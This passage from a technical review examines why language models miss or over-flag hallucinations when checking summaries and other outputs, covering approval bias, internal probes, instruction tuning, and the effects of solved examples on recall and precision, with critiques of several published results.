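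FINAL's false alarms suggest that models do apply standards that the prompt didn't set. The team read 100 false alarms from each model, and two kinds were the most common. In the first, the model missed an easy inference, such as that "a Japanese spacecraft" and "the Hayabusa2 probe" were the same thing. In the second, it flagged the summary for leaving something out, for example that the mission was "a major achievement". The prompt had asked only about facts in the summary that could not be verified from the text, though an omission might be a fair criticism of a summary. The less common kinds included objections to harmless changes of wording, like "spacecraft" for "probe", and errors that the model had made up.

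A vague standard is less clearly a cause of missed errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied the information a model was given when it checked another model's output. Providing the source accounted for the whole gain in errors found, raising recall by 0.322. Stating the requirements for the output gave the largest reduction in false alarms, about 3.6 fewer per error-free answer. The results did not follow the pattern the researchers had predicted, so the exact sizes deserve some caution. But they suggest that an unstated standard explains false alarms better than it explains missed errors.

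More specific instructions can also have side effects. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model checked written explanations for several kinds of error, including omission, where an explanation leaves out a premise that its conclusion needs. When the model was told to concentrate on omissions, the share it found rose by 11 percentage points. But its false-alarm rate on sound explanations rose from 20% to 50%, and it became worse at finding contradictions and hallucinations. The instruction changed which errors the model reported and made it more likely to report them, but didn't improve its performance overall.

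Neither study tests the idea directly. A better experiment would use the same set of true but unsupported statements throughout and change only how firmly the prompt states that they count as errors. If recall rose sharply and false alarms did not, many of the original misses would have come from misunderstanding the task.

### A tendency to approve

Another proposal is that models are inclined to say that things are fine. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, call this agreeableness bias. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge it. Human experts had labeled the feedback from six of the models.

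The judges generally accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call the second figure the true-negative rate, which is the same as a detector's recall. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. Overall accuracy hides the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

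These results come from a single task, and most of the invalid feedback was bad advice. Only about a fifth of it referred to code that did not exist in the student's program, which is the closest match to a hallucination. A low true-negative rate also shows only that a judge approves too much, not that agreeableness is the reason. The judge might just be unable to see that the advice is wrong.

*Judging the Judges* (2024) tries to separate a judge model's accuracy from its tendency to approve. Its statistical model assumes that a judge gets some share of its verdicts right and guesses the rest, and estimates how often a guess is "correct". By these estimates, GPT-4 got 87% of its verdicts right and guessed "correct" 69% of the time on the rest. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 66% and 99%. Most of the judges leaned toward approval when guessing, but JudgeLM-7B, a small specialist judge,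 leaned the other way.

The tendency to approve too much evidently depends on the task and the prompt at least as much as on the model. Llama 2 70B did the opposite on ReaLMistake's claim-checking task, where it flagged most of the sound responses.

In a test on mathematics, *ProofPatch* (2026) found no general tendency to approve statements. A model compared statements written in Lean, a language that a computer can check, with their ordinary-language versions. It caught 87% of the Lean statements that did not match. On hard, graduate-level mathematics, it flagged too many statements, marking 78 of 143 and being right about only 40.

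A more specific explanation is that models judge their own writing leniently. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this self-enhancement bias. The paper measured how often a judge prefers one answer to another, which is different from missing an error in a single text.

In ReaLMistake, GPT-4 caught far fewer of the faulty claim checks it had written itself than of those written by Llama 2 70B. Claude 3 Opus caught slightly fewer of Llama's errors than of GPT-4's, so Llama's errors were not easier to catch in general. GPT-4 may favor its own text, or the gap in knowledge or reasoning that led it to make a mistake may also prevent it from seeing the mistake later.

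### Judgements that do not reach the answer

Some researchers think that a model can register an error internally and still not report it. To investigate this, they look at the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token, which is a word or part of a word. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right.

Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

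Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, applied this method to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions, and the probes predicted which answers were wrong. The signal was strongest at the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares the probes with P(True), which relies on asking the model whether its answer was correct. Both methods used the answer tokens. Winobias tests whether a model can work out who a pronoun refers to, even when the answer goes against a gender stereotype.

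| Model and method | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, asked | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, asked | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, probe | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. In these cases, the models usually gave a wrong answer even though they could produce the right one and their internal states distinguished it from the wrong ones.

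The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes were trained on labeled answers to the same kind of question, while the models had none. Probes trained on one task also did poorly on others, where they rarely beat a method that used only the probabilities of the output tokens. The researchers concluded from this that models have no universal signal for truth.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, found a similar gap. It tested three models on about 1,700 factual questions without supplying any documents, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. On average, probes scored 40% higher than the best method based on the models' output, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even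 though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Other researchers doubt that such probes detect truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training. The same learned association can produce both correct and incorrect answers. For example, Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, so a model may wrongly say he was born there. For Llama 3 8B, detection methods scored an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that came from strong associations like this, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association.

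Later tests of internal-state detectors have given mixed results. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that leading detectors and simple probes both fell to near chance on data unlike their training data. *PARALLAX* (2026) retested a range of methods with corrected code, and several, including MIND and HaloScope, scored close to chance. Two others, DRIFT and SAPLMA, consistently did better.

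These studies mostly concern a model's own answers. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) come closer to error detection in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, missing every invalid conclusion, but a probe on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

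Most of that information had reached the model's output. Before producing a word, a model computes a score for each word that could come next. "Yes" always scored higher than "no", but the gap tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89. The scores therefore separated valid from invalid conclusions well, but the threshold for answering "yes" was in the wrong place. Moving it by a fixed amount raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

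This is an extreme case. The 8-billion-parameter model from the same family was 94% accurate when the researchers restricted it to the two answer words. They also warn that a high probe score doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge in studies of models' own answers, where ten simple features of the visible text predicted errors at least as well as probes did.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect on larger models. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained probes with the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" and got an AUROC of 0.815. When they changed "correct" to "incorrect", the same probes' AUROC fell to 0.650. It recovered to 0.802 after they removed the parts of the probes that reacted to the instruction's wording. The models' own verdicts also became less reliable under reversed or negated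 wording, even though the corrected probes could still read a judgement from the models' internal states.

With the ordinary question, though, the probes revealed little beyond the models' own preference for one answer over the other. The published averages imply that this preference had an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.815 for the probes. These figures measure only ranking, so a badly placed threshold could still make the models miss errors.

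O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like checking a summary, in *A Single Direction of Truth*. They gave a model a source text followed by a continuation that was either faithful or contained a made-up detail, then trained a probe to tell the two apart from the model's internal states at the final full stop. The probe reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles. It scored lower on stories with a purely logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, with an F1 of 0.75 for one model and 0.84 for a larger one.

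These scores show that a model's internal states can contain information about whether a statement is supported, as well as whether it is true. But the researchers did not ask the model for a verdict, so they could not measure how much of that information it would have failed to report. The errors were also synthetic, and GPT-4.1 had invented most of the unsupported details. True additions, which FINAL's models missed most often, are harder to detect. A probe for truth would pass "Ryugu" because it is true, which is also why a model passes it.

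### Is instruction tuning to blame?

Some of these problems might come from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Villuri and colleagues note that training on human preferences rewards fluent, confident and agreeable answers but doesn't directly check a model's internal states. Such training could teach a model to approve the text it is given. In the 2024 ReaLMistake results, the chatbots that people preferred tended to miss more errors. This is consistent with that explanation, but those models also differed in many other ways.

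The best way to find out is to compare a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its instruction-tuned version. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024) comes nearest to this comparison. It found that tuning made Mistral 7B more faithful to its instructions and sources but worse at question answering and at detecting hallucinations. However, Mistral 7B is only one small model from 2023, and its lower detection score could come from false alarms or missed errors.

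Other studies compare base and tuned models on related measures. In *HACK* (2025), about 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had a certainty of at least 0.9. A model that is more certain of its own mistakes might also be less likely to flag them. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) tested four open models and found that tuning made them more likely to accept false information from a user. This could make a detector trust the summary too much, but it could also help the detector follow the source rather than its own memory. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that tuned models produce fewer hallucinations, which doesn't show whether they are better or worse at detecting them.

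None of these studies compares recall and false-alarm rates for base and tuned versions of the same model on the same unsupported statements, so the role of instruction tuning is still unclear. A fair comparison is hard with a zero-shot prompt, because a base model may fail only because it doesn't follow the instruction. Researchers could instead give both versions the same solved examples, or compare the probabilities each assigns to "yes" and "no".

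## What does one example change?

One solved example can change how many errors a model catches and how many false alarms it raises, but few studies compare zero-shot and one-shot prompts directly. The most detailed comparison is in the contract study by Roy Choudhury and colleagues, but the study's published figures contradict its written conclusions. Research on related tasks suggests that a model given only one example may copy that example's label.

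### One flawed clause

In the harder part of the contract study, four models had to list every flawed passage in a contract, explain what was wrong with it, and name any law it conflicted with. The zero-shot prompt defined a contradiction and described five kinds of flaw. The one-shot prompt added an altered clause and the answer the researchers expected.

Each of the two examples showed a different type of conflict. In the first, a contract's definition of "content" covered only text and images, but a later section gave a company the right to perform the content publicly. In the second, a duty to act in good faith had become a duty to "attempt" to do so, which conflicts with California law.

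A listed passage counted as a hit if it shared at least one sentence with an inserted flaw. The researchers then calculated two error rates:

- The miss rate is the share of inserted flaws that the model failed to list. It equals 1 minus recall.
- The extra rate is the share of listed passages that matched no inserted flaw. It equals 1 minus precision.

In the detailed results from Roy Choudhury and colleagues, the example mostly raised the miss rate and lowered the extra rate. They report the opposite effect, especially for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table averages their published rates over ten categories of flaw and keeps their column names. Each cell gives the zero-shot result, then the one-shot result.

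| Model and contracts | Extra rate (%) | Miss rate (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, CUAD | 80 → 72 | 78 → 81 | 0.21 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ContractNLI | 66 → 54 | 70 → 75 | 0.32 → 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, CUAD | 61 → 60 | 57 → 58 | 0.41 → 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ContractNLI | 51 → 47 | 53 → 53 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CUAD | 80 → 74 | 53 → 58 | 0.28 → 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ContractNLI | 68 → 65 | 49 → 50 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
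| Llama 3.3 70B, CUAD | 82 → 79 | 71 → 68 | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ContractNLI | 65 → 65 | 58 → 59 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the column names for precision and recall. With the names as printed, GPT-4o-mini's precision on ContractNLI rose from 34% to 46% while its recall fell from 30% to 25%. If the names were swapped, recall rose and precision fell, which fits the written conclusion.

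But there are reasons to think the names are right. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract in the yes-or-no test, which fits its many extra flags and fewer misses here. Each example answer also contained only one flaw, while the altered contracts averaged about three in CUAD and four in ContractNLI, so a model that imitated the example too closely would list too few. Swapping the names also wouldn't fix every mismatch. The researchers write that error rates were higher on ContractNLI, but both rates are lower there for every model.

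The study therefore doesn't show whether one example makes a model flag more or less. The F1 scores are more reliable because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays the same if the two are swapped. With the example, F1 rose by at most 0.05, and every model still made many mistakes.

Performance improved more clearly on ambiguities, where vague or conflicting wording leaves a term or duty unclear. Both examples involved this kind of flaw. Across the models and contract collections, both error rates fell in 8 of the 16 comparisons on ambiguities, but in only 6 of the 64 on other kinds of flaw. This pattern doesn't depend on the column names either. It suggests that an example mainly helps models find errors like the one it contains, but it was picked out afterward from noisy figures, and ambiguities may respond to examples for some other reason.

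The example did little to help models mark the right passage. Roy Choudhury and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-1, which scores how many words two passages share on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven of the eight averages changed by 1.3 points or less. The eighth, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on CUAD, fell from 67.1 to 64.2.

Even that drop may be a data error. The model's score in one of the ten categories fell from 82.1 to 49.5, which is enough to account for the whole change in the average. In the same entry, the score for shared word pairs (56.7) is higher than the score for shared single words, which should not happen because matching pairs consist of matching words.

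The explanations also changed little, by at most 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Legal citations improved slightly more. On ContractNLI, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations that matched the right law rose from 7.4% to 10.8% according to one judge model and from 8.7% to 12.3% according to another. The example showed what a citation should look like, but it couldn't supply the legal knowledge needed for most of the other citations.

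### From silence to an answer

An example should help most when a model flags almost nothing without one. *FactCHD* (2023), a test of detecting factual errors in answers, comes close to showing this. Llama 2 chat tended to miss errors with only instructions, and its detection improved significantly with a few examples, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the first example.

An improvement like this may also have little to do with recognizing hallucinations. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 scored very low without examples partly because it didn't reliably follow the instructions for its answer. If a scoring program can't read a verdict, the model may appear to have missed an error that it detected. An example can raise the score by showing the expected form of the answer, even if the model's judgement doesn't change.

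A single example can also make a model much worse. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested single examples on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, which is close to checking a summary against its source. In most cases, models did best with an example labeled "entailment", meaning that the second text followed from the first. One model showed no significant difference between labels. But Phi-4's performance dropped sharply on one dataset when it received a single example, because it gave the same answer to every item, which in hallucination detection would mean flagging everything or nothing.

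### The pull of the label

A single example has only one label. If it shows a hallucinated summary, the model may learn what counts as a hallucination, or it may learn that "hallucinated" is the usual answer. The prompt has no example with the other label to rule out the second possibility.

The best-known evidence that examples can bias a model's answers comes from GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested it on tasks such as sorting texts by topic and judging whether film reviews were positive. It favored labels that were common in the prompt (majority label bias) or near the end of the prompt (recency bias). On a task with 14 topics, its average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. Drops like this happened because GPT-3 often repeated the example's label.

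The bias often acted like a shift in the threshold. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 labelled too many reviews positive at a cut-off of 50% probability. Raising the cut-off to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, so the model's probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones well.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labeled data. They replaced the new case with something empty, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each answer. An unbiased model should favor neither answer. They then divided the probabilities for each real case by the ones for the empty case:

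> corrected score of an answer = its probability for the real case ÷ its probability for the empty case

As an invented example, a one-shot prompt might make a model answer "hallucinated" with a probability of 0.8 for an empty summary and 0.6 for a real one. The corrected score for the real summary is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, for "hallucinated" and 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 2, for "sound", so the verdict changes to "sound". The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on the tasks it was tested on. It may suit hallucination detection less well, because an empty summary contains no unsupported statements, so "sound" is the right answer and an unbiased model should favor it.

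Newer models can still follow the labels in their examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with up to 8 billion parameters, giving each eight examples of a simple task, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", the models recognized at most 12% of the dogs. With an equal mix of labels, they recognized 51% to 86%. Qwen3 8B recognized 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but none when all eight were.

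In one small Llama model, the internal states in the middle layers indicated the right answer almost every time, but the later layers overrode it. The examples therefore kept the model from giving an answer it had already worked out.

Instruction tuning didn't remove the effect. When Liu gave instruction-tuned models the examples as plain text, identical labels lowered their accuracy by 52 to 87 percentage points compared with mixed labels. Using the chat format from the model's training reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families. Eight identical labels are a much stronger signal than one, so these figures probably overstate the effect of a one-shot prompt. The models were also small. *BiasICL* (2025) cites research suggesting that newer models may resist majority label bias better, while *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model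 In-Context Learning* (2026) cites measurements in which resistance varied widely between models and tasks.

### When the model is a judge

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) describes the closest test to hallucination detection. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The researchers gave it four solved examples and varied how many were labeled "yes", meaning the answer was acceptable. The 200 answers sampled from each of two datasets stayed the same, so only the examples could change the verdicts.

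Two people labeled the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. By these labels, 87 of the 200 answers in the first dataset, NExT-QA, were wrong and 113 were right. The counts below were calculated from the published error figures.

| Labels of the four examples | Wrong answers caught, of 87 | Right answers rejected, of 113 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes", three "no" | 54 | 30 | 64% | 62% |
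| Two of each, first set | 47 | 42 | 53% | 54% |
| Two of each, second set | 54 | 36 | 60% | 62% |
| Three "yes", one "no" | 21 | 7 | 75% | 24% |

With mostly "yes" examples, the judge caught 21 of the 87 wrong answers. On the second dataset, MSVD-QA, it caught 21 of 73, compared with 38 to 42 with the other sets of examples. With mostly "no" examples, the judge rejected about as many answers as it did with a balanced set, so those examples did not make it stricter.

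Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so "yes" examples strengthened that tendency while "no" examples first had to counteract it. Their own figures give little support for this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three of four comparisons. The lopsided result also rests on one set of mostly "yes" examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The researchers give good reasons to think the labels were responsible, but a repeat with matching questions would be more convincing.

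In tests with a single example on the full datasets, the judge accepted an average of 61.0% of NExT-QA answers after a "yes" example and 55.9% after a "no" example. On MSVD-QA, the figures were 78.4% and 71.0%. There were only two examples with each label, and on NExT-QA the judge accepted slightly fewer answers after one of the "yes" examples than after one of the "no" examples. The model that wrote the answers saw the examples too, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the judge.

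The choice of example mattered more than whether there was one. On NExT-QA, acceptance was 55.1% without an example and ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% with one, depending on which of five examples was used. Someone who tried only the best example would have reported a gain of 16 percentage points, but the average gain was 6 points and was not statistically significant. In the contract study, Roy Choudhury and colleagues used one fixed example for each type of conflict, and the changes they found were mostly smaller than this spread. A different example might have moved their results in either direction.

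### An error, a sound text or a pair

These results suggest how different examples should affect a hallucination detector. The Marie Curie example from the first section illustrates the options. Its source reports only that her notebooks will go on display in London in May.

The hallucinated summary, which adds her Nobel Prizes, should raise recall if the model learns from it that additions count as errors even when they are true. But it may also raise false alarms if the model just copies the label.

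A sound example might read "People in London will be able to see Marie Curie's notebooks in May", with the answer "None". It shows that the detector should accept paraphrases and easy inferences, so it should reduce false alarms about harmless changes of wording. But it doesn't show what counts as an error, and if detectors react as Ahmad and colleagues' judge did, it would also make them miss more hallucinations.

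A contrasting pair shows a hallucinated summary and a sound summary of the same source. Each label appears once, and the only important difference between the summaries is the unsupported detail, so the pair shows what counts as a hallucination more precisely than either example alone. The order could still matter, because GPT-3 tended to predict the label nearest the end of the prompt. Since the pair contains two examples, a fair test would compare it with a prompt containing two hallucinated examples and another containing two sound ones.

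No published test seems to compare these options for hallucination detection. *Med-HEAL* (2026) compares a correct example, an incorrect one with its correction, and both together, but its models were answering questions about medical records rather than checking someone else's answers. An example that helps a model avoid a mistake in its own writing may not help it notice the same mistake in a finished text.

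Including errors in the examples has some theoretical support. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a detector trained only on correct statements generally cannot learn to recognize false ones, but can if its training also includes labeled false statements. The proof concerns training, whereas a prompted model has already learned a great deal about true and false statements. An example without errors can therefore still help, but if the prompt contains only such examples, the model has to rely on the instruction and its training to decide what counts as an error.

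## What do several examples change, and when do they do harm?

Adding several solved examples to a prompt has no consistent effect on hallucination detection. In one test, examples led models that had flagged few errors to flag more, and those that had flagged too many to flag fewer. In other tests, examples more than doubled a model's score on one dataset, made almost no difference on another, or lowered the score. The effect depends on how the model behaves without examples and on the examples themselves, including where their labels come from and how closely they resemble the new case.

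### Cautious and liberal models grew more alike

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tested a prompt with three example summaries and their answers on FINAL, their set of sound and faulty summaries. Without examples, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged errors cautiously, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B flagged them more freely. Each cell below gives the zero-shot result, then the few-shot result. The last column, calculated from recall and precision, shows how many entries a model listed for every 100 errors in the summaries.

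| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Entries per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 50 → 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.26 → 0.44 | 0.78 → 0.74 | 0.40 → 0.56 | 33 → 59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.46 → 0.66 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 107 → 59 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.53 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.51 → 0.52 | 106 → 84 |

With examples, GPT-4o's lists became almost twice as long and Gemini's almost half as long. The model with the longest lists made about three times as many entries as the one with the shortest when no examples were given, and this ratio fell to 1.6 with examples.

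Average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.54, but nearly all of the gain came from the two cautious models. Gemini and Llama lost some recall and gained precision, so their F1 barely moved. Whether Gemini improved depends on what the user needs. It missed 61% of the errors instead of 51%, which is worse for someone who wants to catch everything. But it raised about 20 false alarms for every 100 real errors instead of 58, which would save an editor a lot of checking.

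The examples may have moved the models in opposite directions because they address both a common miss and a common false alarm. In the first solved summary, the source describes a fire at a house in Forest Gate, and the summary places it in "east London". Forest Gate is in east London, but the solution lists the location as an error because the source doesn't mention it. Models missed true additions like this more often than any other error. The third solved summary reports the fatal stabbing of a cat but leaves out a second cat that someone shot. Its solution is "None" because an omission doesn't count as an error. Omissions were among the most common false alarms. Removing one solved summary at a time would test this explanation.

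Copying the number of errors in the examples doesn't explain the results. The three solved summaries contain an average of two errors each, so copying that number would have raised Gemini's average from the roughly 1.6 entries per summary it listed without examples. With the examples, its average fell to about 0.9.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the examples, though, because a model's zero-shot and few-shot prompts may also have different instructions. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt and, for each model, kept the one with the higher F1 on 140 summaries set aside for this purpose.

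GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because it had suggested many of the errors in FINAL when given a prompt with two of the same three solved summaries. A similar prompt could lead it to the same errors again. This doesn't apply to Claude, whose recall rose almost as much.

### From no examples to eight

Hussain and colleagues varied the number of examples in their study of mental-health chatbots. They used 174 responses from their new dataset, half of them hallucinated, and 486 from the public one. Half of the public sample was probably hallucinated too, because the full public dataset contains 243 hallucinations, which is half of 486. The table gives F1 for each number of examples.

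| Model and dataset | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, public | 0.230 | 0.280 | 0.394 | 0.445 | 0.516 |
| GPT-4o, public | 0.093 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, new | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o, new | 0.126 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4o-mini, new | 0.043 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.109 | 0.129 |

On the public dataset, both models improved with each increase in the number of examples, and GPT-5 was still improving at eight. We can estimate recall from these scores if the sample was evenly split and each model's flags were right at least half the time. Under those assumptions, GPT-5 caught 13% to 15% of the hallucinations without examples and 35% to 53% with eight. GPT-4o caught about 5% without examples and 17% to 20% with eight.

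GPT-5's estimated F1 score with eight examples is consistent with two very different results. It could have caught 35% of hallucinations with no false alarms, or 53% while flagging as many sound responses as hallucinated ones. F1 alone can't show which is closer to its actual performance. Even GPT-5's best F1 score was below the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every response in a sample split evenly between sound and hallucinated ones.

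On the new dataset, the changes amount to a handful of responses. With two examples, GPT-4o-mini caught about seven of the 87 hallucinations instead of two. In the study's main comparison, apparently on the same responses, it had an F1 of 0.169 without any examples. This is higher than all of its few-shot scores, so other details of the setup mattered at least as much as the examples.

GPT-4o was tested on both datasets, and its score tripled on the public data but hardly changed on the new data, so differences between models don't fully explain the gap. The public dataset's hallucinations may be more alike, in which case a few examples would represent the rest better. A conventional classifier that Hussain and colleagues trained on labeled responses also did better on the public data, with an F1 of about 0.85 versus 0.72 on the new data.

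Examples did little to improve the detection of omissions. On the new dataset, GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.678 without examples and between 0.670 and 0.700 with them. On the public dataset, its score fell slightly, from 0.609 to between 0.581 and 0.593, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.606 to a high of 0.664 with six examples. GPT-5 had already flagged omissions freely in the main comparison, so it had less room to gain by flagging more.

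### Examples on top of a detailed instruction

Another comparison found no benefit from examples. *ToolHACE* tests whether models can find errors in answers based on the output of software tools. The faulty answers contradict the tool's output, add unsupported material, offer an action no available tool can carry out, or omit information the user asked for. About 45% of the 11,606 test answers contain no errors.

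The few-shot prompt contained five solved cases, one with no error and one for each kind of error. The table gives average F1 scores with and without these cases.

| Model | Judging whole answers | Marking the wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.95 → 63.83 | 65.79 → 66.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.50 → 55.25 | 65.51 → 63.55 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 65.90 → 63.56 | 67.84 → 67.15 |

These figures contradict the paper's text. The researchers write that examples sharply reduced every model's ability to mark which passage was wrong but left whole-answer scores broadly similar. In their table, scores for marking passages changed by two points or less, and the largest drop was in GPT-5.4-mini's whole-answer score. The text may describe an earlier set of results.

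The passage scores also cover only faulty answers whose error type the model had already named correctly, so a model could miss more errors without lowering this score. The whole-answer scores are more useful for judging how examples affect detection overall.

The examples may have helped so little because the zero-shot prompt was already detailed. It defined each kind of error, explained how much text to mark and included short illustrations. In one illustration, a tool returns the college basketball team "Gonzaga" but the answer has "Miami". One of the five solved examples also has the wrong basketball team, so it mostly repeats the instruction. FINAL's zero-shot prompts were much shorter, with a definition and a warning to ignore omissions but no illustrations, so solved examples had more to add.

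### Labels from a model and labels from people

A team that has no labeled examples can ask a language model to make some. Allen, Polat and Groth (2024, *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6*) tried this in an early competition on detecting hallucinations in short texts such as definitions, translations and paraphrases. In one case, a model had defined "inundate" as "To fill with water", and the detector had to decide whether this was close enough to the reference definition, "To cover with large amounts of water; to flood".

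The system first had GPT-4 judge 64 unlabeled items for each kind of task, several times each and without examples. It then chose one item with each label, "hallucination" and "not hallucination", according to how consistent the verdicts on it were. If *p* is the share of verdicts that were "hallucination", the score for consistency was:

> *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*)

For example, with five verdicts and natural logarithms, full agreement would score 0, a 4–1 split −0.50 and a 3–2 split −0.67. The system therefore chose the items on which GPT-4's verdicts had been most consistent and added them to the prompt with those verdicts as labels.

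To find out which parts of the prompt helped, Allen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on the competition's practice data. The model was more accurate without the prompt's two machine-labeled examples, but with them, the share of its verdicts that were "hallucination" followed the share of people who voted that way slightly better. Removing the definition of hallucination hurt the results much more than removing the examples.

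Accuracy rose when the team used two examples per label instead of one, but using more than two added little. The original prompt may therefore have contained too few examples to help.

The system chose examples on which GPT-4's verdicts were identical, which could also have caused problems. GPT-4 may have been wrong every time. If it regularly accepts true additions, for instance, it could label one as sound in every verdict, and the next model would receive it as a correct example. Consistent verdicts also tend to come from easy cases, which show little about where to draw the line between a hallucination and an acceptable paraphrase.

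*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) takes the opposite approach with FaithJudge, a detector whose examples are annotated by people. The researchers tested it on FaithBench, which contains summaries of each article by ten language models. When FaithJudge checks one summary, its prompt contains the other nine summaries of the same article, with every known hallucination marked. The annotations include the hallucinated passage, a reference to the source and a label (unwanted, benign or questionable).

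FaithJudge substantially outperformed existing detection methods, but besides having human labels, its examples had the advantage of being about the same article as the summary it had to check. Different models can make the same mistake about an article, so FaithJudge may sometimes only have to recognize an error already marked in the annotations. This is less of a problem for a leaderboard, where new models keep summarizing the same articles. For a new article, people would first have to annotate several other summaries, so they might as well check the new summary themselves.

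### Examples that resemble the new case

Similar examples don't always help, as Bodla and colleagues found when they compared ways of choosing two solved examples from a large labeled collection. Their methods included these four:

- The nearest-neighbor method chooses the examples whose representations inside the model are most similar to that of the new case.
- BM25, a standard search formula, chooses examples that share distinctive words with the new case.
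- The perplexity method chooses the examples whose text the model finds most predictable.
- GA-ICL, the researchers' own method, trains a small network to group the model's internal representations by label. Each label gets a central point, called a prototype, and the method uses items close to the learned prototypes as examples for every new case.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the dialogue and question-answering parts of HaluEval.

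| Model and task | Nearest neighbor | BM25 | Perplexity | GA-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, dialogue | 14.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, questions | 12.7 | 69.0 | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, questions | 7.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| Falcon3 3B, questions | 5.8 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B, dialogue | 59.7 | 57.0 | 52.0 | 69.6 |
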